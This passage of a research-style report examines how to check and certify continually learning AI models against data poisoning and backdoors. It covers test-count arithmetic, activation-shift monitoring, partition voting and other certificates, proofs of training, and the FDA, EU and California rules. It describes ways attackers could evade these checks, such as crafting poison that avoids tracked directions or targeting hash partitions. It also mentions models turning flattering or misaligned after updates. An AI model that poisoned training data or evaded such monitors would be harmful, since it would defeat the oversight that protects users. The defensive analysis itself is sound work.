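n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 691,000

A single failure raises the requirement from 691,000 tests to about 923,000. If a model is updated every five hours, completing 691,000 tests between updates requires running and grading 38 prompts a second without a break. A developer that wants the same assurance separately for ten languages needs 6.9 million tests.

The conclusion applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker's chosen inputs or a backdoor's trigger. The grader must also be able to detect the fault. Testing a million conversations wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's flattery if the grader looked only for harmful instructions. Even a failure rate just under 1 in 100,000 could mean almost 4,000 failures a day for a service like Cursor Tab, which handles 400 million requests daily.

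The risk left by each check accumulates over frequent updates, as in the earlier calculation for a safety behaviour that nobody repairs. Suppose a check wrongly passes 0.1% of harmful updates. A model updated every five hours receives 1,752 updates a year, and if all of them were harmful, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would pass. The table shows how much this chance depends on the share of updates that are harmful.

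| Updates a year | All harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 52 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,752 | 83% | 16% | 1.7% |

The first column of percentages applies if attackers poison every batch. In a system with honest users and a careful developer, the share of harmful updates may be well under 1%, though nobody has measured it for a live model.

The calculation also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. A check with no test for flattery will miss it every time. An attacker who learns which updates pass can keep using the same gap, and the check will then miss nearly all of those attacks, however good it is on average. On the other hand, the calculation ignores staged rollout and monitoring, which may catch a bad version before it reaches most users.

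The 0.1% figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to establish. To show with 99.9% confidence that a check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful updates, a developer would have to create about 6,900 harmful updates to test it on, and the check would have to catch them all. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of harm the developer had thought to create.

### Comparing a model's internals before and after

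A developer can also look inside the network. For each test prompt x, software can record the activations a(x), the intermediate numbers that the network computes, in both the old version and the new one. It can then measure how far they have moved along a direction v that researchers associate with some bad behaviour:

shift = v · (a_new(x) − a_old(x))

A large shift could be a reason to hold back an update even if the model's answers still look normal.

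There is good evidence that such directions exist for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to an unmodified model made it misaligned. Removing them from the weight gradient instead had no effect, which suggests that a check should examine activations as well as changes to the weights.

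The comparison works only if a direction found in the old model means the same thing in the new one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test that supports this assumption. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Pushing the activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The old direction evidently still worked, but about half of the misalignment remained, so a check that tracked only honesty might miss much of it.

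Some effects of an update might be predictable before training starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to decide which questions to test first.

All three experiments studied misalignment that the researchers had induced themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for, but a developer checking a live update wouldn't. The figures from Domingues and colleagues show that deception and flattery can shift by very different amounts in the same model, so tracking one direction is unlikely to detect changes in both. A backdoor may barely affect the activations until its trigger appears in the prompt. An attacker who knows which directions the developer tracks could look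 for poisoned data that doesn't shift the model along them, and none of the experiments included such an attacker.

The comparison might have flagged the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had been tracking a direction for flattery, but anyone who had thought to track one could also have written an ordinary test for flattery.

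## Whether proofs can cover what a hostile data stream teaches

A certified region of weights protects what a model could already do, but it doesn't restrict what the model learns inside that region. A spam filter could keep its guaranteed accuracy on last year's mail while hostile users teach it that a new scam is harmless. Certificates against poisoning cover new learning by proving that a model would give the same answer even if an attacker had added or changed a limited number of training examples. Researchers mainly get these proofs either by training many models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote, or by calculating limits that hold for every training run the attacker could have caused.

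### Voting over separate parts of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every answer. Each example's part depends only on a hash of that example, so adding a poisoned example can't move any others. The poisoned example therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote. This holds only if training is deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort each part before training and fix the random seeds.

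Suppose 500 models vote 320 to 180 that a message is safe. Each changed vote closes the gap by two, so 69 changes leave the vote at 251 to 249, and a 70th makes it a tie. The answer therefore holds against 69 added examples, or 70 if ties go to the original answer. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another.

In a stream of a million examples a day, an attacker who supplies 0.01% contributes 100 a day and passes the guarantee's limit of 69 in less than 17 hours. Even if those 100 examples fall at random, they reach about 91 of the 500 parts, and an attacker who knows the hash function can send each one to a different part. Past 69 the guarantee no longer holds, but the attack may still fail, because the proof assumes that every poisoned example changes a vote.

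A developer could get a more useful guarantee by hashing the user's account instead of the training example. Everything from one account would then train the same model, and the vote described above would be safe against up to 69 hostile accounts, however much each one sent. An attacker with thousands of accounts would still defeat it.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives how many examples can be added or removed while half the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer.

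| Data | Training examples | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
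| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models gives the attacker more votes to change, but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 1,000 models, fewer than half the answers on photographs were right, so the method couldn't guarantee half of them. The best result on photographs was nine examples in 50,000, or 0.018%.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then train on all the images without their labels, and 1,000 models tolerated 392 false labels on the photographs with 89.0% accuracy. Chatbot users both write the messages and rate the answers, so a developer could seldom rely on this stronger guarantee.

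*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example to train several models, in a pattern that strengthens the method's guarantee. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poisoned data.

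Voting suits a guard better than a chatbot because a guard only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", while 500 chatbots would rarely write the same answer. The chatbots could vote on each next token instead, but an attacker who changed one close vote could change the rest of the answer. Storing 500 full copies would take a lot of memory. Using adapters on one frozen base would avoid that, but the proof would cover only the data that trained the adapters.

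The proof also compares two datasets that differ only in the attacker's examples. In a loop like Cursor's, a poisoned model also changes the examples that come from honest users' reactions to it, so the total number of changed examples could exceed the limit even if the attacker's own stay below it.

The arithmetic is the same for hostile and honest examples, so if 69 hostile examples can't change an answer, 69 honest corrections can't either. The Rapid Response experiments relied on a guard that could learn to recognize a new jailbreak from a single example. A developer can't have both that speed and this kind of guarantee on the same answer.

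### How much poison any learner can withstand

If each model in the vote trains on n examples out of a total of N, there are N/n models. Even a unanimous vote can't tolerate more than about half that number of poisoned examples:

most poison tolerated ≈ N / 2n

A task that takes 5,000 examples to learn can therefore tolerate at most one poisoned example in 10,000, the same 0.01% as in the stream above, and a task that takes a million can tolerate at most one in two million.

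In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

Their reasoning compares two possible worlds. Suppose one example in 1,000 mentions a certain medicine. In one world, every mention says it is safe for children, and in the other, every mention says it isn't. A learner needs about 1,000 examples, on average, to see one mention. An attacker who edits one example in 1,000 can make data from the first world look exactly like data from the second, and then no learner can tell which world it is in. An ordinary user can usually only add examples, but adding as many false mentions as there are true ones would also leave the learner with no way to tell which are true. For the same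 reason, an attack on an obscure subject needs few false examples.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in simplified settings, including one where the learner has to memorise unrelated facts and another where the data form a round cloud for each class. It is unknown whether the conjecture holds for language models. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate the damage from attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The conjecture treats each test input separately, while an attacker with that aim has to damage many of them with the same poison.

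If the conjecture is right, partition voting is close to the best possible defence, and further progress requires models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on altered copies of each image as well as the originals, which helps a model learn more from the same data. The added copies doubled the number of poisoned examples that voting tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without lowering accuracy. A pre-trained model needs few examples to learn a new task, so voting over adapters may tolerate a larger share of poisoned examples than voting over models trained from scratch.

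### Using the date of each example

A limit on the number of poisoned examples is hard to enforce when one person can pose as many users. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attack's timing instead. They assume that attackers can't set the dates on their examples, so an attack that began in June can't include examples dated May. A developer can meet this condition by recording when each message reaches the developer's servers and protecting those records from tampering.

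In one version of their method, the developer trains a new model each month on that month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. An attacker who started seven months ago can affect only the newest seven models, even by supplying millions of examples. Suppose the vote is 20 to 4, with the newest seven all in the majority. If the attacker changed all seven votes, the original answer would still win 13 to 11. An attacker who had started eight months ago could force a tie.

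Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort 191,939 headlines, published by the news site HuffPost between 2012 and 2017, into 41 categories. Each of the 24 monthly models was a single layer on top of the same frozen language model, RoBERTa, so RoBERTa had to process each headline only once. A single model trained on the latest month was 54% accurate, and the vote was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of headlines, Wang and Feizi could prove that no attack begun in the previous eight to 11 months could have changed the answer. The guarantee also covered attacks at any time in the past that lasted up to six to nine months.

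This would work well against an attack like the one on Tay, which lasted a day and would have reached one monthly model, or two if it spanned two months. It doesn't work against a steady share of hostile users, because they are present in every month's data. Its protection also depends on how often the developer updates. With a new model every five hours, 24 models cover only five days. Covering eight months would take more than 2,300 models, all in agreement.

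Old votes also slow down honest learning. A certificate against everything sent in the last eight months means that honest users couldn't have changed the answer in that time either. On world news headlines, a model trained on the latest month was 59% accurate, while one trained on the latest 12 months was 26% accurate. For travel headlines, the longer period was better, at 62% compared with 52%. A developer could use a long voting period for subjects that change slowly and a short one for news, with less protection for news.

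### Bounding every possible training run

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, analyse a single model under ordinary training. They calculate a range for each weight that contains every value the attacker could have produced:

1. Before training, each range contains only the starting weight.
2. For every example in a batch, the software calculates the lowest and highest gradient that any weights in the current ranges could give, both with and without poisoning.
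3. It assumes that the attacker poisons the n examples that matter most, and works out the lowest and highest possible average gradient.
4. It applies the update rule to get new ranges. The highest gradient sets the new lower limit, and the lowest gradient sets the new upper limit.
5. It repeats this for every batch.

At the end, the software checks whether the model would give the same answer for every choice of weights in the final ranges, much as it does for a certified region.

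The one-weight model from earlier shows how the ranges grow. The weight starts at 3, the step size is 0.05, and each batch has ten examples, each with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10. The attacker can replace one of the ten answers with anything from 0 to 10. A clean batch raises the weight to 3.8 and the worst poisoned batch raises it only to 3.6, so the range after one step is 0.2 wide. The next table compares the weights the attacker could produce with the range the calculation gives.

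| Training steps | Real range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 13.96 |

The real range stops growing because the nine honest examples keep pulling the weight back towards 5. The calculation loses this effect because it combines the highest weight with a gradient that only the lowest weight could produce, and each step starts from the previous step's exaggerated range. After ten steps the real model's answer is at least 8.98, but the calculated range is so wide that it guarantees almost nothing.

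The bounds exaggerate an attacker's influence further in large networks. The software picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, though a real attacker would have to poison the same examples for all of them. The bounds also loosen with every layer. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Neither suits a model that keeps training indefinitely.

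The basic method assumes that the attacker can change each example only by a limited amount. To cover arbitrary examples, the developer has to clip gradients, reducing any value that is too large, so that no example contributes more than κ. Then n poisoned examples can directly move a batch's total by at most nκ. The limit n applies to each batch, so it fits a stream better than a limit on the whole dataset would. In batches of 10,000, the attacker with 0.01% of the data has one example per batch on average. The developer would have to shuffle the day's data, or the attacker could get all 100 poisoned examples into the same batch by sending them at once.

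The experiments used small models:

- On household electricity data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units kept a meaningful limit on its error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.
- On scans of the retina, Sosnin and colleagues trained only the later, fully connected part of a small image network to separate normal from abnormal scans. Each batch of 6,000 included 3,000 scans of a condition that was new to the model. The attacker had to mislabel about 600 of these before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level the model had before the extra training.
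- For a self-driving system, they retrained the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles. The guaranteed error grew with the number and size of the false angles.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) compares partition voting with bounding the training run on digits with false labels. Partition voting gave stronger guarantees in every setting compared, but the paper reports that a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while bounding the training run took a few seconds.

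The 2025 paper also shows how much a more exact calculation can narrow the ranges. It used a model with ten weights, trained in 14 batches on 128 points, one of which could have a false label. The simple calculation took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation, which considered the whole training run at once, reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Checking every possible false label confirmed that the exact ranges could not be tighter. The exact calculation gets much harder as the model and the number of steps grow, so it is far from practical for a language model.

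### An attacker who watches each update

A user of a model that keeps learning can see how it reacts and choose the next message accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove limits on what such an attacker can do. The attacker in their analysis sees every weight after every update. They assume that each example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker and that its values stay within a set range.

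Instead of tracking a range from step to step, they look for a score λ that can be worked out from the current weights. For any choice of λ, the attacker's average damage over a long run can't exceed the largest value of:

expected λ after the update + damage now − λ now

The maximum is over all possible weights and poisoned examples. When the software adds this up over many updates, each λ cancels the one before it and only the damage remains. A poor choice of λ still gives a valid but loose limit.

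In the one-weight model, let the damage e be the amount by which the weight falls short of 5. The worst poisoned batch changes e to 0.6e + 0.2. If λ is 2.5e, the expression becomes:

2.5(0.6e + 0.2) + e − 2.5e = 0.5

The average shortfall can't exceed 0.5, however long training continues. This is the true limit from the table, which the range calculation no longer gave by the second step. The guarantee doesn't weaken with more updates because it accounts for the honest data pulling the weight back.

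Bose and colleagues applied the method to estimating averages and to single-layer classifiers. In tests on three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit. They also used human ratings to train a reward model, which scores how helpful or correct an answer is. BERT, a frozen language model, turned each answer into a list of numbers, and they trained only the one layer on top of it. They leave deep networks to future work.

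Of these certificates, this one comes closest to covering a model that learns from live users, but it limits only the average harm over time, so a short burst of serious harm could stay within the limit. It also requires knowing what honest data look like. Bose and colleagues chose their training settings using similar datasets, and a sudden change in what honest users ask could make the certificate wrong.

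Researchers are still extending certificates to other attacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) concerns backdoors and uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Certifying a chatbot whose own weights change would be a much larger step than certifying the single layers trained in the headline and reward experiments.

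### Proofs that training ran as declared

All these certificates depend on how the developer trained the model. If the developer skipped the clipping or let two parts of the data mix, the guarantee fails, and an outsider looking at the finished weights might not notice. Cryptographic proofs of training can help. The developer first publishes commitments, which fix the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that the declared training steps, applied to the committed data, lead to the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

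Such a proof is stronger than a signature, which shows only who approved a file. But it doesn't establish that the data were trustworthy. If the committed dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the proof will correctly confirm that the model trained on them. A proof also has to cover how the developer chose the random starting weights, because in Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor, the attacker rigs those weights and then follows the normal training procedure.

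Some proofs cover the result of training instead of its steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof for language models that the committed weights reach a stated score on a public set of texts, using the declared model design and metric. A developer can't swap in other weights or claim a better score. A poisoned model could still pass, because a backdoor needn't affect the score on texts that lack its trigger.

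Generating these proofs is slow. *zkDL* (2023) reports a proof time of just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 64 examples. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need almost two hours per update, so only two updates could be proved in a five-hour release cycle. Newer systems may be faster, and proving only the training of a small adapter could take less computation, although the calculation still has to pass through the frozen weights.

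An earlier approach, called proof of learning, takes less computation. The developer saves versions of the model during training, and a checker repeats a few of the steps between them. Different chips round numbers differently, so the checker must accept small mismatches. Researchers have used that tolerance to forge convincing training records with less work than real training. Cryptographic proofs remove the need for this tolerance by fixing the arithmetic exactly, which is one reason they take so much more computation.

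## Whether approval can attach to a process of change

Regulators usually approve a product as it is when they examine it. For a model that keeps changing, they can require a new approval for each significant version, or they can approve in advance the ways it may change. A regulator who accepts that test results describe only the tested weights will tend to prefer the first option. US law already allows the second option for medical devices, and the EU has adopted a version of it for high-risk AI.

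### Change plans for medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. This advice isn't binding, although the statute is. The FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

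1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device must reach after it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance, and a change that fails them for good doesn't go ahead.
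3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, to guard against a slow decline over many updates. The statute has a similar protection for comparisons between products. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a competitor must make that comparison with the version the FDA reviewed. The competitor can't use a version that the manufacturer later changed under its plan until the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

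A plan can't allow changes to what the device is for. The FDA also expects that most changes to the conditions or patients the device covers will be too hard to judge in advance. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

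### Allowed and disallowed changes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when its model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new version catches more than 88%. If the new version catches 90% of the n emergencies in the test data, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is:

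0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n)

With 400 emergencies this comes to 87.1%, and the update fails. With 1,600 it comes to 88.5%, and the update passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. If it passes, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and records the change without making a new submission.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software in a way its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company also needs a new submission, because the approval covers the method of testing as well as the planned change.

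### Devices that update themselves

The FDA's guidance covers devices that update automatically, but the agency is cautious about them. It "will consider" plans for these devices, suggests that manufacturers limit how far a device can change, and encourages them to discuss the plan with the agency early. A plan should state how often devices will update, which could be once a year or continuously, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own.

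It is unclear how common change plans are, or whether any authorised device learns continuously in use. The guidance gives no count of these plans and names no such device. In all its examples, the manufacturer makes the change.

The testing rules would also be hard to apply to a device that learns continuously. The manufacturer has to keep the test data separate from training, and explain how it will avoid bias if it uses the same test data repeatedly. If each test of a monitor required 1,600 new emergencies, a hospital that saw five a day would need 320 days to collect them. A hundred such hospitals could do it in just over three days, but only if they all used the same version of the monitor.

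### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

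Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

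A 2026 amendment delayed these rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether a model's own learning would count as a design change.

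*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples of how hard the line is to draw. In one, a company regularly retrains its recruitment system on the latest 12 months of applications. This looks like maintenance, but it could make the system more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the provider defined the first one, so providers have a reason to define it broadly. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

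A bigger gap is that approval for the way one model changes doesn't cover other systems that depend on its output. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and its provider retrains it under a plan fixed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the risk score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. Their providers tested them with the old scores. After the retraining, the alarm could start to miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it and no single system has had a substantial modification.

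### What a provider can determine in advance

Article 43(4) helps only if the provider can foresee how learning will change the system. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a general-purpose model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. Mathematical certificates set such limits, but mainly for small classifiers and a specified set of cases.

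Without such a technique, a provider can't promise that training will keep the model's behaviour within a limit. It can only test each version and withhold those that exceed the limit. In practice, a change plan for a large model is therefore a release check with pass marks that the provider has agreed in advance. That would suit a company that tests a new version every few hours, as Cursor has done, but not a model that learns from each message, because there would be no time for testing.

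### General-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. The models have no single intended purpose, so the definition of a substantial modification doesn't fit them well. If a company modifies a general-purpose model, Recital 109 limits the company's duties to those concerning the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

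In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats further training by the original provider as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor guide to how much an update affects safety. Training on ten examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, was enough to remove Llama-2's refusals.

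Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring the change in behaviour instead. A tester scores the old and new versions on several broad abilities and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + …

If four scores go from 6, 5, 7 and 4 to 6, 6, 5 and 4, the distance is 3. A regulator could treat the changed model as a new one when the distance exceeds a threshold, and the study leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers. For a model that keeps learning, the regulator would have to measure the distance from the last version it examined, not from the previous update.

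This measure can miss dangerous changes because it covers only abilities. A model that stops refusing to write malware may be as capable as before, so its distance could be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest measuring tendencies as well. A hidden backdoor could also leave the distance at zero.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count saved notes about a user as a change to the model, because the notes only change its input. But they accept that the notes might count as a change to the wider AI system. The rules on high-risk AI apply to systems, so a provider may need to plan for a growing memory even if the weights never change.

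### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

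These large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, but they must publish how they decide. The law requires disclosure, and no regulator approves the model or its updates. A large developer whose model learned continuously could treat each update as minor and report rarely, if that was consistent with its published method.

### When users change the model

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that models that keep learning would cause serious problems for AI regulation. Laws such as SB 53 use training computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. If each user's copy gains new abilities in use, that measure becomes less reliable and an audit done before release goes out of date. There could also be at least as many models as users. Some commentators would rather regulate the developer's general conduct than particular models,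 but that is also difficult if the important changes happen after the model has left the developer.

Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent who uses it unintentionally teaches it, over time, to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the problem but probably couldn't have recognised it, while the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should be liable. He worries that learning in use could separate expertise from control. AI companies now have both, which makes them the natural target for regulation.

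Change plans partly settle who is responsible for a model that changes after approval. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer remains responsible for every version, even if hospitals supplied the data, and must hold back any version that fails its tests. In the EU, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal role and duties of its provider.

The Act lists pricing for life and health insurance as a high-risk use. If the agent sold either, the software company would probably be the provider, and would remain so as long as the model's learning stayed within its plan. If the learning went beyond the plan, the agent's firm could arguably become the provider of a system it doesn't understand, which is the outcome Wilf-Townsend worries about. The Act doesn't decide who compensates the clients.

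The argument is weaker for a service like Cursor's, where one company trains and runs a shared set of weights. That company still has the expertise and the control, and there is only one current model to examine. The argument is strongest for a model that learns on a user's own computer, where a developer would struggle to enforce any plan. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may want to control how developers allow their models to change, which is close to what a change plan already does.

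### Ordinary drift and deliberate attack

Most of the evidence in these schemes concerns ordinary drift. The FDA wants test data that represent the patients a device will serve, including important subgroups. Such data can show that retraining has made the device worse for older patients, but they are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. An appendix to the guidance includes suggested questions about what controls prevent "malicious addition or deletion of data" and whether the manufacturer can roll back an update. A manufacturer could answer these by describing its access controls, without testing the training process against poisoned data. That may be reasonable for a device that learns from hospital records, since few outsiders can add to them, but it would be inadequate for a chatbot that learns from anyone with an account.

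The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Biased outputs can do this without an attacker. For example, a recruitment system might recommend few women, so the company hires few, and the next round of training data contains few successful women.

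Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". It isn't clear how this applies to a customer who poisons a model through ordinary ratings, since the customer is authorised to use it. The article also doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand. Technical standards could set a figure, but they are late, which is one reason for the 2026 postponement.

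The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, may offer a better template. Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance on when a software update is a substantial modification under that law. One factor is whether the update makes new attack scenarios possible. A provider applying that question to a model's learning would have to consider what hostile users could teach the model, as well as how its average accuracy might change. SB 53 has a narrower security rule, which requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or theft, but poisoned feedback changes the weights through the developer's own training process.

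None of these schemes specifically requires a provider to poison its own training data and measure the result, but a plan in the FDA's format could include such a test. It might require the manufacturer to copy the training system, add 250 false records from ten accounts, retrain the copy and check that it still catches at least 88% of emergencies in every patient group. Passing would be evidence of resistance only to similar attacks, so the manufacturer would have to keep adding new attacks to the test. Under the current guidance, each revision of the plan would generally need the FDA's approval.
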